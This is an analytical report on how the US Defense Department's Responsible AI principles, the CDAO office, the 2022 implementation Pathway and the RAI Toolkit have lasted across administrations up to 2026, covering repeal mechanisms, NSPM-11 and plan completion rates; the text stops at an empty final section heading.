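# How well the Pentagon's Responsible AI principles, offices and toolkit have lasted across administrations

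## What the Pentagon built, and what it would mean for it to last

The United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has used the name Responsible AI (RAI) since 2021 for its approach to making artificial intelligence systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. The approach consists of five AI Ethical Principles, adopted in February 2020; a June 2022 plan for carrying them out, called the Pathway; a small office and a council that coordinate the work; and the RAI Toolkit, a voluntary online self-assessment for AI project teams, opened to the public in November 2023.

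The department built these pieces over about six years, under presidents of both parties. Nearly all of them rest on documents that one senior official signed and a successor can withdraw. Staff cuts and policy changes in 2025 and 2026 made it unclear how much would remain, and people who work on AI safety need to know before they treat these bodies as lasting partners. The answer depends largely on what counts as remaining, since a principle can still be official policy after the people who applied it have left.

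### From Project Maven to the AI Ethical Principles

In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from companies, universities and nonprofits, urged the department's leaders to set up a central organization for applied AI research, according to *JAIC*, a short note from the AI governance research group GovAI. The department did so on June 27, 2018, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan signed a memo creating the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under the chief information officer, Dana Deasy. The services and agencies had to coordinate with Deasy on any AI initiative worth more than $15 million a year. In the memo's opening paragraph, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), Shanahan asked for "boldness and alacrity" in pursuing AI together with a "strong commitment to military ethics and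 AI safety".

The Center had less power than the $15 million rule suggests. Its director was a different Shanahan, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Shanahan (2019) said the Center would not control how the services ran or funded their own projects. He also said his staff had borrowed language from section 238 of the 2019 defense authorization act, the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy, to frame the Center's role. That law supported the general effort to coordinate military AI, but a memo had created the Center itself.

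The principles came out of a labor dispute at Google. The company was a contractor on Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and which uses AI to pick out objects in imagery and video. Some 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the work, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis then asked the Board to draft ethical principles for military AI. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) says he did so because the department's leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance. If that is right, the principles were from the start partly meant to win over people outside the Pentagon, and they were most useful to the department while it felt it needed to do so.

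The Defense Innovation Board spent 15 months preparing its *AI Principles*, published on October 31, 2019. It held public listening sessions at two universities and round tables with AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It also received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested the draft in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. The final document proposed five principles and made twelve recommendations for putting them into practice. These called for, among other things, a senior steering committee under the deputy secretary, a method for sorting AI uses by risk, and a yearly conference on AI safety. The first recommendation was that the Center should advise the Secretary on the "policy issuances to ensure the lasting nature of these AI ethics principles".

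The Board could only advise, so none of this was binding. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper made the principles official in a memo dated February 21, 2020, during President Trump's first term. They say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, described them as closely aligned with the Trump administration's efforts on trustworthy AI and named the Center as the focal point for carrying them out. However, under the department's current rules, a memo from the Secretary does not count as an "issuance."

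### The 2021 handover and the Hicks memo

President Biden took office eleven months later, and his administration kept the principles even though its predecessor had advertised them as its own. On May 26, 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed them in a memo to the department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of Defense, 2021). She cited the principles by date, reprinted all five almost word for word, and added that they applied to AI capabilities of any scale, in business systems as well as in war.

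Hicks also gave the effort its name, Responsible AI, and a structure of six "foundational tenets":

- RAI governance, meaning oversight and accountability both across the department and within each component (a military service, combatant command or agency).
- Warfighter trust, which she hoped to earn through training and through a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence, and feedback from users.
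- AI product and acquisition lifecycle, or tools and guidance that build risk management into a system from design through purchase and use.
- Requirements validation, so that RAI appears in the formal statements of what a new system must do.
- Responsible AI ecosystem, covering work with universities, industry, other agencies and allies, and the promotion of international norms.
- AI workforce, which meant recruiting, training and keeping people who understand the subject.

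Hicks set up the RAI Working Council and had the Center coordinate its work. Its members were to be colonels or their civilian equivalents from the services, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the general counsel, the inspector general and many policy offices. She gave the components 14 days to name their representatives, and gave the Council 90 days for a first draft of an implementation plan and 150 for the final version.

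The principles survived their first change of administration, in 2021, under fairly favorable conditions. The text was fifteen months old, the Center was still growing, and the incoming deputy secretary wanted to do more of the same work. The handover shows that the principles could pass from one party to the other, but it is little evidence of how they would fare under leaders who wanted fewer checks or in an office that was losing staff.

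### The Pathway, the CDAO and the toolkit

The 150 days ran out on October 23, 2021, and the Pathway appeared about eight months late, in June 2022. It divides the six tenets into 64 tasks, which the department calls lines of effort, and names an office responsible for each. In March 2022, while the Pathway was overdue, RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that the Pentagon's interest was "not waning" but that practical application was still at an early stage.

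By then the Center was already being replaced. In December 2021 Hicks had ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which also refers to the office). According to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021), the new office would absorb the Center entirely, as its "successor organization", and take in the Defense Digital Service and the chief data office. The Center closed in 2022, four years after its founding, under Hicks, who had recently made it the coordinator of Responsible AI. Pentagon offices open and close this way even when their sponsors are happy with the work, so a closure alone is poor evidence that anyone has abandoned the task.

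The RAI Toolkit followed in November 2023. On November 18, 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election, Hicks signed the Department of Defense directive *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), a formal charter for the CDAO. A directive carries more weight than a memo, and this one makes the CDAO responsible for AI assurance, which means testing and monitoring systems to give grounds for confidence that they work as intended and that people can correct them when they do not. This duty expressly includes applying the 2020 principles.

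### How 2025 differed from 2021

The fullest public account of what happened next is *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Its history of the guidance lists nothing between a 2023 strategy and January 2026, a year after the inauguration, when the Secretary issued a new AI strategy. The new strategy kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but tied it to using models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. In 2021, by contrast, the incoming leadership had restated the old text within about four months and built on it.

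In August 2025 the department placed the CDAO, which had reported to the top of the department, beneath the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026. CDAO officials also admitted to the auditors that the Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to a passage from the audit quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

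The change of administration does not explain all of this. The Council's silence began in late 2024, probably while Hicks was still in office, and the officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The new administration also had no obvious partisan reason to reject the principles, which Trump's first administration had adopted, although the Council, the Pathway, the CDAO and the toolkit all dated from the Biden years.

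The case officials made for Responsible AI may also have made it easier to cut. From the beginning, they defended it as a way to move faster. Hicks wrote that trust would strengthen military capability, and GAO describes the goal as speeding up adoption while keeping to lawful and ethical principles. That argument helped the principles survive the change from a Republican to a Democratic administration in 2021. But a leader who comes to think that reviews and self-assessments slow adoption can use the same argument to cut them, claiming to serve the program's original purpose.

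### Who can undo what

Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War, and its head the Secretary of War. The department's newest rules use "DoW" for new documents and leave "DoD" on many old ones, while GAO was still writing "DOD" in October 2026. The change can mislead readers looking for older policy. The department's news story on the Hicks memo, *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, is now on war.gov under a banner about a "historical collection" whose contents may be out of date. The banner refers to the old web page and does not repeal any policy.

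How a policy is repealed depends on the kind of document that contains it. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), an instruction that took effect in January 2026, contains the rules for most of these documents.

A policy memo needs only the signature of the Secretary or deputy secretary, and either of them can replace or cancel it with another. It sits outside the department's regular process for making policy, so the instruction demands no consultation and no legal review before it changes. Outsiders also have trouble following its fate, because the official website shows unclassified policy memos only to people with a government access card. The 2020 principles and the Hicks memo are both of this kind. (A "directive-type memorandum" is something else, a stopgap that goes through the regular process and normally expires after two years.)

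A strategy sets out aims and priorities and usually lasts until officials write a new one, which they can do without arguing against the old one. GAO noted in following up an earlier audit that the 2023 data and AI strategy superseded both the 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy. The Pathway is closer to a strategy than to a standing rule.

A directive binds the components until the department revises or cancels it. In nearly all cases the Secretary or deputy must sign it. They can also undo it, but this takes time because other offices, including the inspector general, get to comment and lawyers must review the text. The standard timetable allows at least 98 working days for a substantive change and 51 for a cancellation, though leaders can order a faster one. The delay gives people inside the department a chance to object. Directives are still subject to politics, because the instruction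 requires the responsible office to check every year that each policy agrees with the law and with "the policies of the current administration".

A presidential memorandum binds the Pentagon, and the Secretary of Defense can't cancel it, but the president who issued it or a later president can. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, lasted until June 2026, when Trump rescinded it and replaced it with NSPM-11.

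A law is the hardest to undo, because Congress has to pass another one, with the president's signature or over a veto. But a law protects only what it contains. Section 238 required the department to coordinate its work on AI, which it could do through the Center, the CDAO or some later body. Congress also makes requests without passing a law. GAO's 2026 audit began with a provision in a Senate committee's report on a defense bill, though GAO can only recommend changes to the Pentagon.

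### Five questions to ask of each part

Five narrow questions give a better picture of how well this arrangement has lasted than asking only whether it still exists. They are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check from outside.

1. Is the text in force? That is, has anyone with the power to do so cancelled it, replaced it or let it expire? A yes is worth having but proves little. Hicks did not formally cancel the 2018 memo establishing the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center until the CDAO's charter of November 2024, more than two years after the Center had closed.

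2. Does it mean the same? Officials can keep a phrase and change its content, which is cheaper than repealing it and attracts less notice. The thing to compare is the definition in the latest document with the one in the original.

3. Is the work done? A plan is a list of promises, and someone has to have kept them. Finished work can also come undone. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort to reach completion was the naming of Responsible AI leads in the components. If a lead resigns and nobody takes over, the task is still complete on paper.

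4. Are there people with authority to do it? This takes a head count and then a look at what those people may decide. The Center of 2019 had a general in charge and a claim to see every large AI project, but no control over the services' money.

5. Do projects use the result? The CDAO had reports of 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. What one would like to know is in how many of them the principles or the toolkit changed a design, a test or a decision to field the system. CDAO's *Responsible AI*, the office's public web page, carries a statement that the department neither develops nor deploys AI out of line with its principles. That is a statement of policy, with no count of projects behind it.

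The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the next. For example, engineers may keep using a good test procedure long after the memo behind it has lapsed.

In a hypothetical case, a deputy secretary signs a memo in 2021 creating an Office of Convoy Software Safety to check route-planning programs before truck drivers depend on them. Nobody has cancelled the memo, so it is still in force, but a later strategy defines safe software as software that arrives on schedule. The office's staff finished three of their twelve tasks before the budget ran out. The one remaining analyst can comment on a purchase but cannot delay it, and the teams that bought the last five route-planning programs never opened the office's checklist. The office's web page still describes it as it was in 2021.

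## Whether the five ethical principles are still in force, and what they now mean

As far as anyone outside the Pentagon can tell, the five AI Ethical Principles are still in force. No known order cancels the February 2020 memo that adopted them, and GAO's auditors still treated them as current policy in October 2026. But the policy around them has changed a great deal. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth redefined "Responsible AI" and spoke against one of the five principles by name. In June, President Trump replaced the presidential memorandum on AI in national security, which also ended a list of banned uses.

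### What each principle asks of a system

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's notice *A Closer Look* gives the adopted wording of the principles in less than a page. The Defense Innovation Board explained the reasoning in a much longer document, published in support of its 2019 proposal. A tester needs both, because the principles are too brief to apply on their own.

Under the "Responsible" principle, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. By the Board's reasoning, when a commander orders gun crews to use a target-recognition program, the choice has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. It is informed only if the commander has had training and knows how the program behaves. A tester can therefore ask who approved the design, the purchase, the testing and the use, and what each of them knew.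 The weak point is the word "appropriate", which also appears in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. US diplomats defended the word in 2016, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon.

"Equitable" commits the department to "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". The Board's example is software that learns from past records which service members to promote, and so repeats any bias in those records. The Board avoided the more usual word "fair" because the Pentagon does not seek fair fights. It thought the principle might matter more outside combat. It also wanted some intentional bias, because a targeting system should favor selecting enemy combatants over civilians. Testers therefore look for unintended bias and for proof that the developers searched for it.

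A system is traceable if the relevant personnel understand it well enough and someone else can audit its methods, data sources and design documents. The Board suggested reviewing how systems had performed after each deployment and logging who used them and for what. This can be hard on a small drone, which has little power and limited data storage, and the Board left that trade-off to further research. Those limits are less of a justification for missing records on larger systems, where a tester can ask for the logs, the design documents and the records of the training data.

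To be reliable, a system needs "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. A test done before the developers retrained the model does not satisfy the principle. A program that predicts attacks from a steady stream of intelligence reports would have trouble meeting this standard. The Board pointed out that there may be no known right answers to check such predictions against, and that errors could accumulate if models in the field receive new data without automatic checks.

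A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can disengage it or switch it off when it misbehaves. The Board worried about AI systems, especially digital ones, that react to an enemy's systems faster than commanders can find a way to de-escalate. Its suggestions included setting limits modeled on the circuit breakers that halt stock trading, and keeping AI cyber systems separate from one another. It did not insist that every system be fully stoppable. The Pentagon already has weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point, and the Board thought a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department.

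The department edited the Board's text before adopting it, mostly to loosen it. The Board had wanted to "avoid" unintended bias, but the department committed only to minimizing it. The Board had also made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, and the department removed that word, along with a reference to "escalatory" behavior. In the reliable principle, it replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". But it also made the language firmer by changing every "should" to "will".

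### The evidence that they remain policy

The best evidence that the principles are still in force comes from GAO, whose auditors could question CDAO officials directly. Their October 2026 report describes Responsible AI, in the present tense, as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". It traces the guidance from the 2020 memo to the January 2026 strategy and mentions no cancellation. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the auditors recommended that the department act on the program's staffing and clarify the role of the council that coordinates the work, and the department agreed. If the department's leaders had considered the principles no longer in force, that would have been the obvious time to tell the auditors.

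Other policies also depend on the principles. The 2022 Pathway states that all Defense Department components "must ensure" their AI is in line with the principles, and the CDAO's 2024 charter makes applying them one of the office's duties. To remove the principles without leaving these references behind, officials would have to change both documents as well as the memo.

The Department of the Air Force, for one, has continued to draw on earlier policy since the new strategy came out. It issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* under the authority of both the January 2026 strategy and the Biden administration's 2023 strategy. In March 2026 it still listed the Pathway and its ethical principles on a public web page.

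However, web pages are weaker evidence than they seem. The CDAO had posted its statement about deploying only AI aligned with the principles by December 2025, a month before the new strategy, so it can't show what the office thought afterwards. The Department of Defense's 2020 news story, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, has the same uninformative "historical collection" banner as the story about the Hicks memo. Outsiders without access to the memo website could also miss a rescission, but it would be odd for GAO to miss one.

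### Two meanings of "Responsible AI"

Hegseth released the Department of War's new AI strategy (2026), a six-page memo dated January 9, 2026, on January 12. It has the same rank as the 2020 memo, so he could have used it to cancel the principles, but he did not mention them. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) correctly noted that the strategy contains nothing about the ethical use of AI, but leaving a policy out of a new memo does not repeal it.

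A single paragraph deals with Responsible AI, under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it Hegseth rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and calls for models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He then gives three orders:

- The CDAO must establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days (by April 9, 2026) as a primary criterion for buying AI.
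- The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8).
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. This order has no deadline.

Hegseth went further in a speech at SpaceX's site in Starbase, Texas, on the day of the release. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he announced the days of "equitable AI" were gone, along with other "DEI and social justice infusions". He said that, "effective immediately", responsible AI would mean objectively truthful AI that the department employs securely and within the law.

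Hegseth rejected the word "equitable" only in the speech, and the Pentagon does not make binding policy through speeches. In the memo he attacked "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", which is different from the unintended bias that the 2020 principle covers. The equitable principle therefore formally remains in force. Even so, few program managers are likely to spend money on a principle that the Secretary has publicly dismissed.

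The old and new meanings of Responsible AI mostly cover different things. Since 2021 the phrase had stood for how the department builds, tests and controls a system. Hegseth uses it to refer to a model's outputs and the uses its vendor allows. Under his definition, a chatbot with no audit trail or off switch could qualify, and a well-tested, well-documented system could fail because its maker forbids certain uses. GAO's report contains both definitions a few pages apart, so readers who see the phrase in a 2026 Pentagon document have to work out which one the writer meant.

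The "any lawful use" language stops vendors from setting their own limits, which is the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, but it does not repeal the limits the department has set for itself. Defense One took the language to mean that AI need only meet the general legal standard for the use of force, rather than a higher standard requiring "meaningful human control", but conceded that the strategy does not explicitly rescind the higher standard. The wording in Directive 3000.09 is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a vendor's terms forbade using its model to select targets without a person's approval, the new language would remove that ban, leaving only the law and the department's own policy.

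The best way to check whether officials have carried out this order is to look at contracts. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) says the department announced agreements with eight AI companies in May to put their systems on its classified networks.

The objectivity benchmarks are hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind the principles. The Board wrote in 2019 that there is "no value-neutrality in any AI system" and that a constant emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading, because the choice of data, measures and uses always builds in some bias. Hegseth did not define objectivity in the memo. DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) reports that in the speech he promised to judge models "on this standard alone", meaning that they should be accurate and relevant to the mission, without ideological constraints. Officials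 who took him literally would ignore reliability and control when buying a model. But the memo already has another primary criterion, that the department must be able to deploy a vendor's latest models within 30 days of public release.

### What officials can waive

The 30-day rule puts particular pressure on the reliable principle. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days was an extraordinary pace for a department that had spent years building ways to test AI throughout its life. Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he listed test and evaluation, along with contracting and hiring, among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate.

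To help eliminate them, he ordered the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". In the speech he called what appears to be the same body a "SWAT team" and said it could also take obstacles to the deputy secretary.

The five principles, the Pathway, the toolkit and the testing rules that components have written for themselves are not in a statute, so on its face the board's power to waive requirements covers all of them. For example, if a service's own rules required three months of testing before each new model went into use, the manager of a logistics program could ask the board for a waiver and, if it agreed, field the model in week four. The board could not waive the same requirement if Congress had put it into law, unless the law allowed waivers.

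Tillipman also noticed that the memo does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace a waived one. The memo also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers. Outsiders could learn more about how much force the principles have in practice from a list of waivers than from the 2020 memo. The CDAO, the office responsible for applying the principles, now reports to the under secretary who runs the board.

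Work on the order to align existing policy seems to have been at an early stage when GAO spoke to the CDAO. Officials told the auditors that the office's Policy Branch "plans to develop new or adjust existing AI policy". It was also running policy "sandboxes", joint efforts with other agencies that compare actual uses of AI with existing Pentagon policy to find gaps and problems with safety or performance. Officials may have edited individual documents in the meantime. Four of the five principles do not conflict with the memo outright. Officials could read the order narrowly and rewrite or strike only "equitable", or they could read it more broadly and treat the testing and documentation behind the other four as blockers.

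### From Executive Order 14110 to NSPM-11

Presidential policy on AI ranks above all of these memos, and Trump has replaced most of what Biden left. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, a broad order on safe and trustworthy AI that Biden had signed in October 2023. The revocation did not affect the Pentagon's principles, which are older than the order and rest on the Secretary's authority. NSM-25, which the order had called for, also remained in place for another sixteen months.

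According to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, NSM-25 directed the government to lead in developing safe AI, use AI for national security and promote international rules for it. Most of the restrictions were in a companion framework, which banned some uses outright. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone. With narrow exceptions, they could not use it to infer people's emotions. They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel. The framework also banned removing humans from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

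For other uses with serious consequences, which the framework called high-impact, agencies had to assess risks, test the system under realistic conditions, check for harmful bias, train operators and have a person oversee the results. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements, but had to justify the waiver in writing and report it.

Trump signed the replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on June 5, 2026. It rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. In its fact sheet, the White House justified the change by saying that NSM-25 had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

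NSPM-11 has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies must get the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. Adaptation means fitting commercial and open-source AI to government uses. Assurance requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also requires that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Accountability bars the use of AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Where the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

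Trump left the detailed rules to the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets policy for classified and military systems. He gave them 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy for governing AI in those systems. The policy is supposed to be consistent, as far as appropriate, with M-25-21, the budget office's April 2025 memo for other government systems, which requires testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses. A policy on that model would bring back much of the old framework's risk management, though not necessarily its bans. The most important thing to check about this layer is whether the two bodies issued the policy and what it contains. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the rules may be secret.

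More guidance was due by October 3, including a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance and standard methods for testing AI. Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. After the 90-day guidance comes out, the Secretary must revise all relevant Pentagon policy to agree with NSPM-11, and then review that policy every year. This is in effect a second order to align policy, this time from the president, and the yearly review gives officials a chance each year to reconsider the 2020 principles.

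### The principles beside the new terms

The table sets each 2020 principle next to the nearest text in NSPM-11.

| Principle | Nearest text in NSPM-11 | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use, privacy and civil liberties | Judgment and care by everyone who develops or uses AI |
| Equitable | A ban on using AI to embed ideological bias | A duty to look for unintended bias |
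| Traceable | No defined term | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation |
| Reliable | "Reliability" and "robustness", with required testing | Explicit, well-defined uses; tests of safety |
| Governable | "Controllability" and, in part, "steerability" | An explicit ability to disengage or deactivate |

"Reliable" has carried over well. NSPM-11 defines "reliability" as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Its "robustness" goes beyond the 2020 text, because a robust system maintains its performance even "outside intended operating conditions", while the principle only requires testing within a system's defined uses. The Board proposed the word "robustness" in 2019, but the department edited it out. However, the word "safety" does not appear in NSPM-11, and the tests it requires are for security and functionality.

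The nearest term to "governable" is "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Switching a system off is surely a corrective action, but a lawyer could argue that the definition does not require an off switch. "Steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. It comes close to what AI researchers call alignment, and none of the five principles covers it. Agencies must give priority to research on all four properties, and the sentence requiring this may be the most useful one in the document for people who work on AI safety.

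The governable principle is about the department's own ability to stop a system, but in NSPM-11 Trump was at least as concerned that someone else might stop it. If a vendor discovers a dangerous fault in a model that the military depends on, it can't disable or alter the model remotely unless the government knows and approves. This restriction would do little harm if officials responded quickly, but it makes the department's own monitoring more important.

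Of the five principles, only "equitable" has fared worse than "traceable". NSPM-11 defines no matching term and does not contain the words "audit" or "transparent". Parts of the principle remain. The government must know about material changes that vendors make, controllability includes monitoring, and staff must be trained in what AI can and can't do. The January strategy requires documentation for AI systems, but only enough to let other companies connect their products. None of these provisions would let an investigator find out which data went into a model that had misidentified a target. The 2020 principle is still the main authority for that.

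The loss of "equitable" may matter more for accuracy than for social policy. In a hypothetical test, a program that distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones gets 95% of 1,000 images right. It is right on 882 of the 900 images (98%) from a region that the training data covered well, but on only 68 of the 100 from a region the data covered badly. A test of overall reliability would show only the 95%, even though drivers in the second region are sixteen times as likely to be misidentified. A tester applying the equitable principle would look for this difference. A good tester applying "robustness" would too, and using that term is perhaps the best way to keep such checks going under leaders who dislike the word "equitable".

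Accountability under the "responsible" principle has moved up the chain of command. The 2020 wording covers all personnel who develop, deploy or use AI. NSPM-11 places the duty on commanders, directors and agency heads, and ties it to civil liberties, privacy and lawful use. An engineer who skips a test is still answerable under the 2020 memo, but NSPM-11 has no comparable rule.

### Continuity or the removal of guardrails

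Experts disagree about how sharp a break NSPM-11 is. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), sees more continuity than change and has doubts mainly about implementation. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two of its experts, has a similarly measured title. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, takes a much more negative view. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

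EPIC is right that guardrails were lost when Trump signed the memorandum, but the loss matters more for some bans than for others. Several of the framework's bans covered conduct that was already illegal, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech, and still is. But inferring a detainee's emotions, or using a poorly tested program to estimate civilian casualties, may well be lawful in some circumstances. In those circumstances the ban was what prevented such uses, and "any lawful use" now favors allowing them. The charge of lip service also has some basis, since the passage on civil liberties mostly commits agencies to obey existing law. Where it refers to privacy, it mentions only "American citizens", while intelligence rules generally protect "US persons", which includes permanent residents.

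For the Pentagon's own principles, though, Horowitz's reading fits the text better. The banned uses were never part of the five principles, and NSPM-11 restates much of "reliable" and "governable" in terms that are at least as demanding. NSM-25 had also pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. His doubts about implementation are more serious. When NSPM-11 was signed, nearly everything needed to turn the four properties into tests that a program can fail was left to documents that had not yet been issued. The 2020 principles had the same problem, which the department tried to solve with the 64 lines of effort in the Pathway.

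## How much of the 2022 implementation plan was carried out

By April 2026, nearly four years after publishing the Pathway, the Pentagon had finished 35 of the plan's 64 lines of effort, or about 55%, according to GAO's count from the CDAO's own records. This is the best single measure of the department's progress, but it is rough because some lines require a whole system of testing and others little more than appointing someone. The count also doesn't show how much of the shortfall dates from after January 20, 2025, when President Trump returned to office. Several of the problems described in the October 2026 audit began before then.

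### How the plan was meant to work

The Responsible AI Working Council prepared the plan, DoD's *U.S. Department of Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022), and organized it around the six tenets in the Hicks memo. Each tenet has a goal. For "warfighter trust", the goal is that operators know the technology well enough to have justified confidence in it. Under the goals come the lines of effort, each with a lead office that coordinates the work even when many others have to contribute. Five of them give an idea of the range:

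- The CDAO was to "fully staff" its Responsible AI office with experts in technology, policy, acquisition, workforce and governance.
- The CDAO was also to develop metrics for the adoption of Responsible AI, including progress on the lines of effort themselves.
- The Responsible AI leads in the components, together with the CDAO and two under secretaries' offices, were to report every AI activity in the department, with its budget line, for a central inventory.
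- The CDAO, the policy office, the general counsel and the services' leads were to "explore whether" the department needed a procedure for checking warfighting systems against the principles. They would then make a recommendation to the deputy secretary.
- The CDAO, with the research and engineering office and the director of operational testing, was to write a framework for testing AI throughout its life. The framework was supposed to explain how to turn the principles into "testable conjectures" for common technologies and missions.

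The CDAO provides guidance, policy and tools, and the components apply them in their own programs. CDAO officials described this to GAO as a federated approach. The components also had to find the people and resources for their own lines of effort. A component that did not want to spend money on Responsible AI could therefore delay its part of the plan without refusing to carry it out.

The leads were supposed to report their progress and any obstacles to the Working Council, which could pass them up to a governing council of four-star rank and, if necessary, to the deputy secretary. If the Working Council did not meet, senior leaders had no regular way of learning that a line of effort had stalled.

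### What 35 finished lines amount to

According to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the department's strategic management plan called for completing 56% of the Pathway by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026, or about 36, 49 and 54 of its 64 lines. Federal fiscal years end on September 30, so in April 2026 the department was still one line short of its September 2024 target and 14 short of its September 2025 target. Meeting the 2026 target would still leave ten lines unfinished more than four years after the Pathway was published.

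There is no known public count of completed lines for January 2025, so these numbers don't show how much of the work was finished under each administration. If the department came close to its 2024 target, it finished almost nothing in the following eighteen months, most of them under Trump. If it missed the target badly, the plan was already well behind under Biden, and officials kept finishing lines after the handover. A congressional office could usefully ask the CDAO to release the completion date of each line, which would settle the question.

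Completing a line of effort may also have changed very little. Officials could complete the one on warfighting systems by sending the deputy secretary a recommendation, even one against having any procedure. Naming Responsible AI leads counts as complete, but the Pathway also called for those leads to have adequate authority, staff and resources, which is much harder to confirm. Under another line of effort, the policy office was to update or supplement Directive 3000.09 with guidance on the principles. The department reissued that directive in January 2023, and Trump ordered an update to it in June 2026, which gives officials an opportunity to remove such guidance.

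The count of completed lines of effort can also understate progress, since useful products may exist even where the department hasn't finished the lines behind them. A 2024 DoD statement lists several, including guidance on fielding generative AI responsibly and, from the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program, open-source software and a set of frameworks for testing AI. The RAI Toolkit is another product of the Pathway.

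The line on metrics was supposed to clear up this kind of ambiguity. But Bureaucracy Times reports that GAO found the CDAO had tracked the completion of individual activities without developing metrics for implementing Responsible AI. The department therefore couldn't tell from its count of finished tasks whether its AI systems had become more trustworthy. The metrics line is very unlikely to be among the 35, and so is the staffing line, since seven of ten authorized positions were empty. The components were supposed to base their own metrics on the CDAO's, so the missing metrics probably delayed other work.

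### The survey of ten projects

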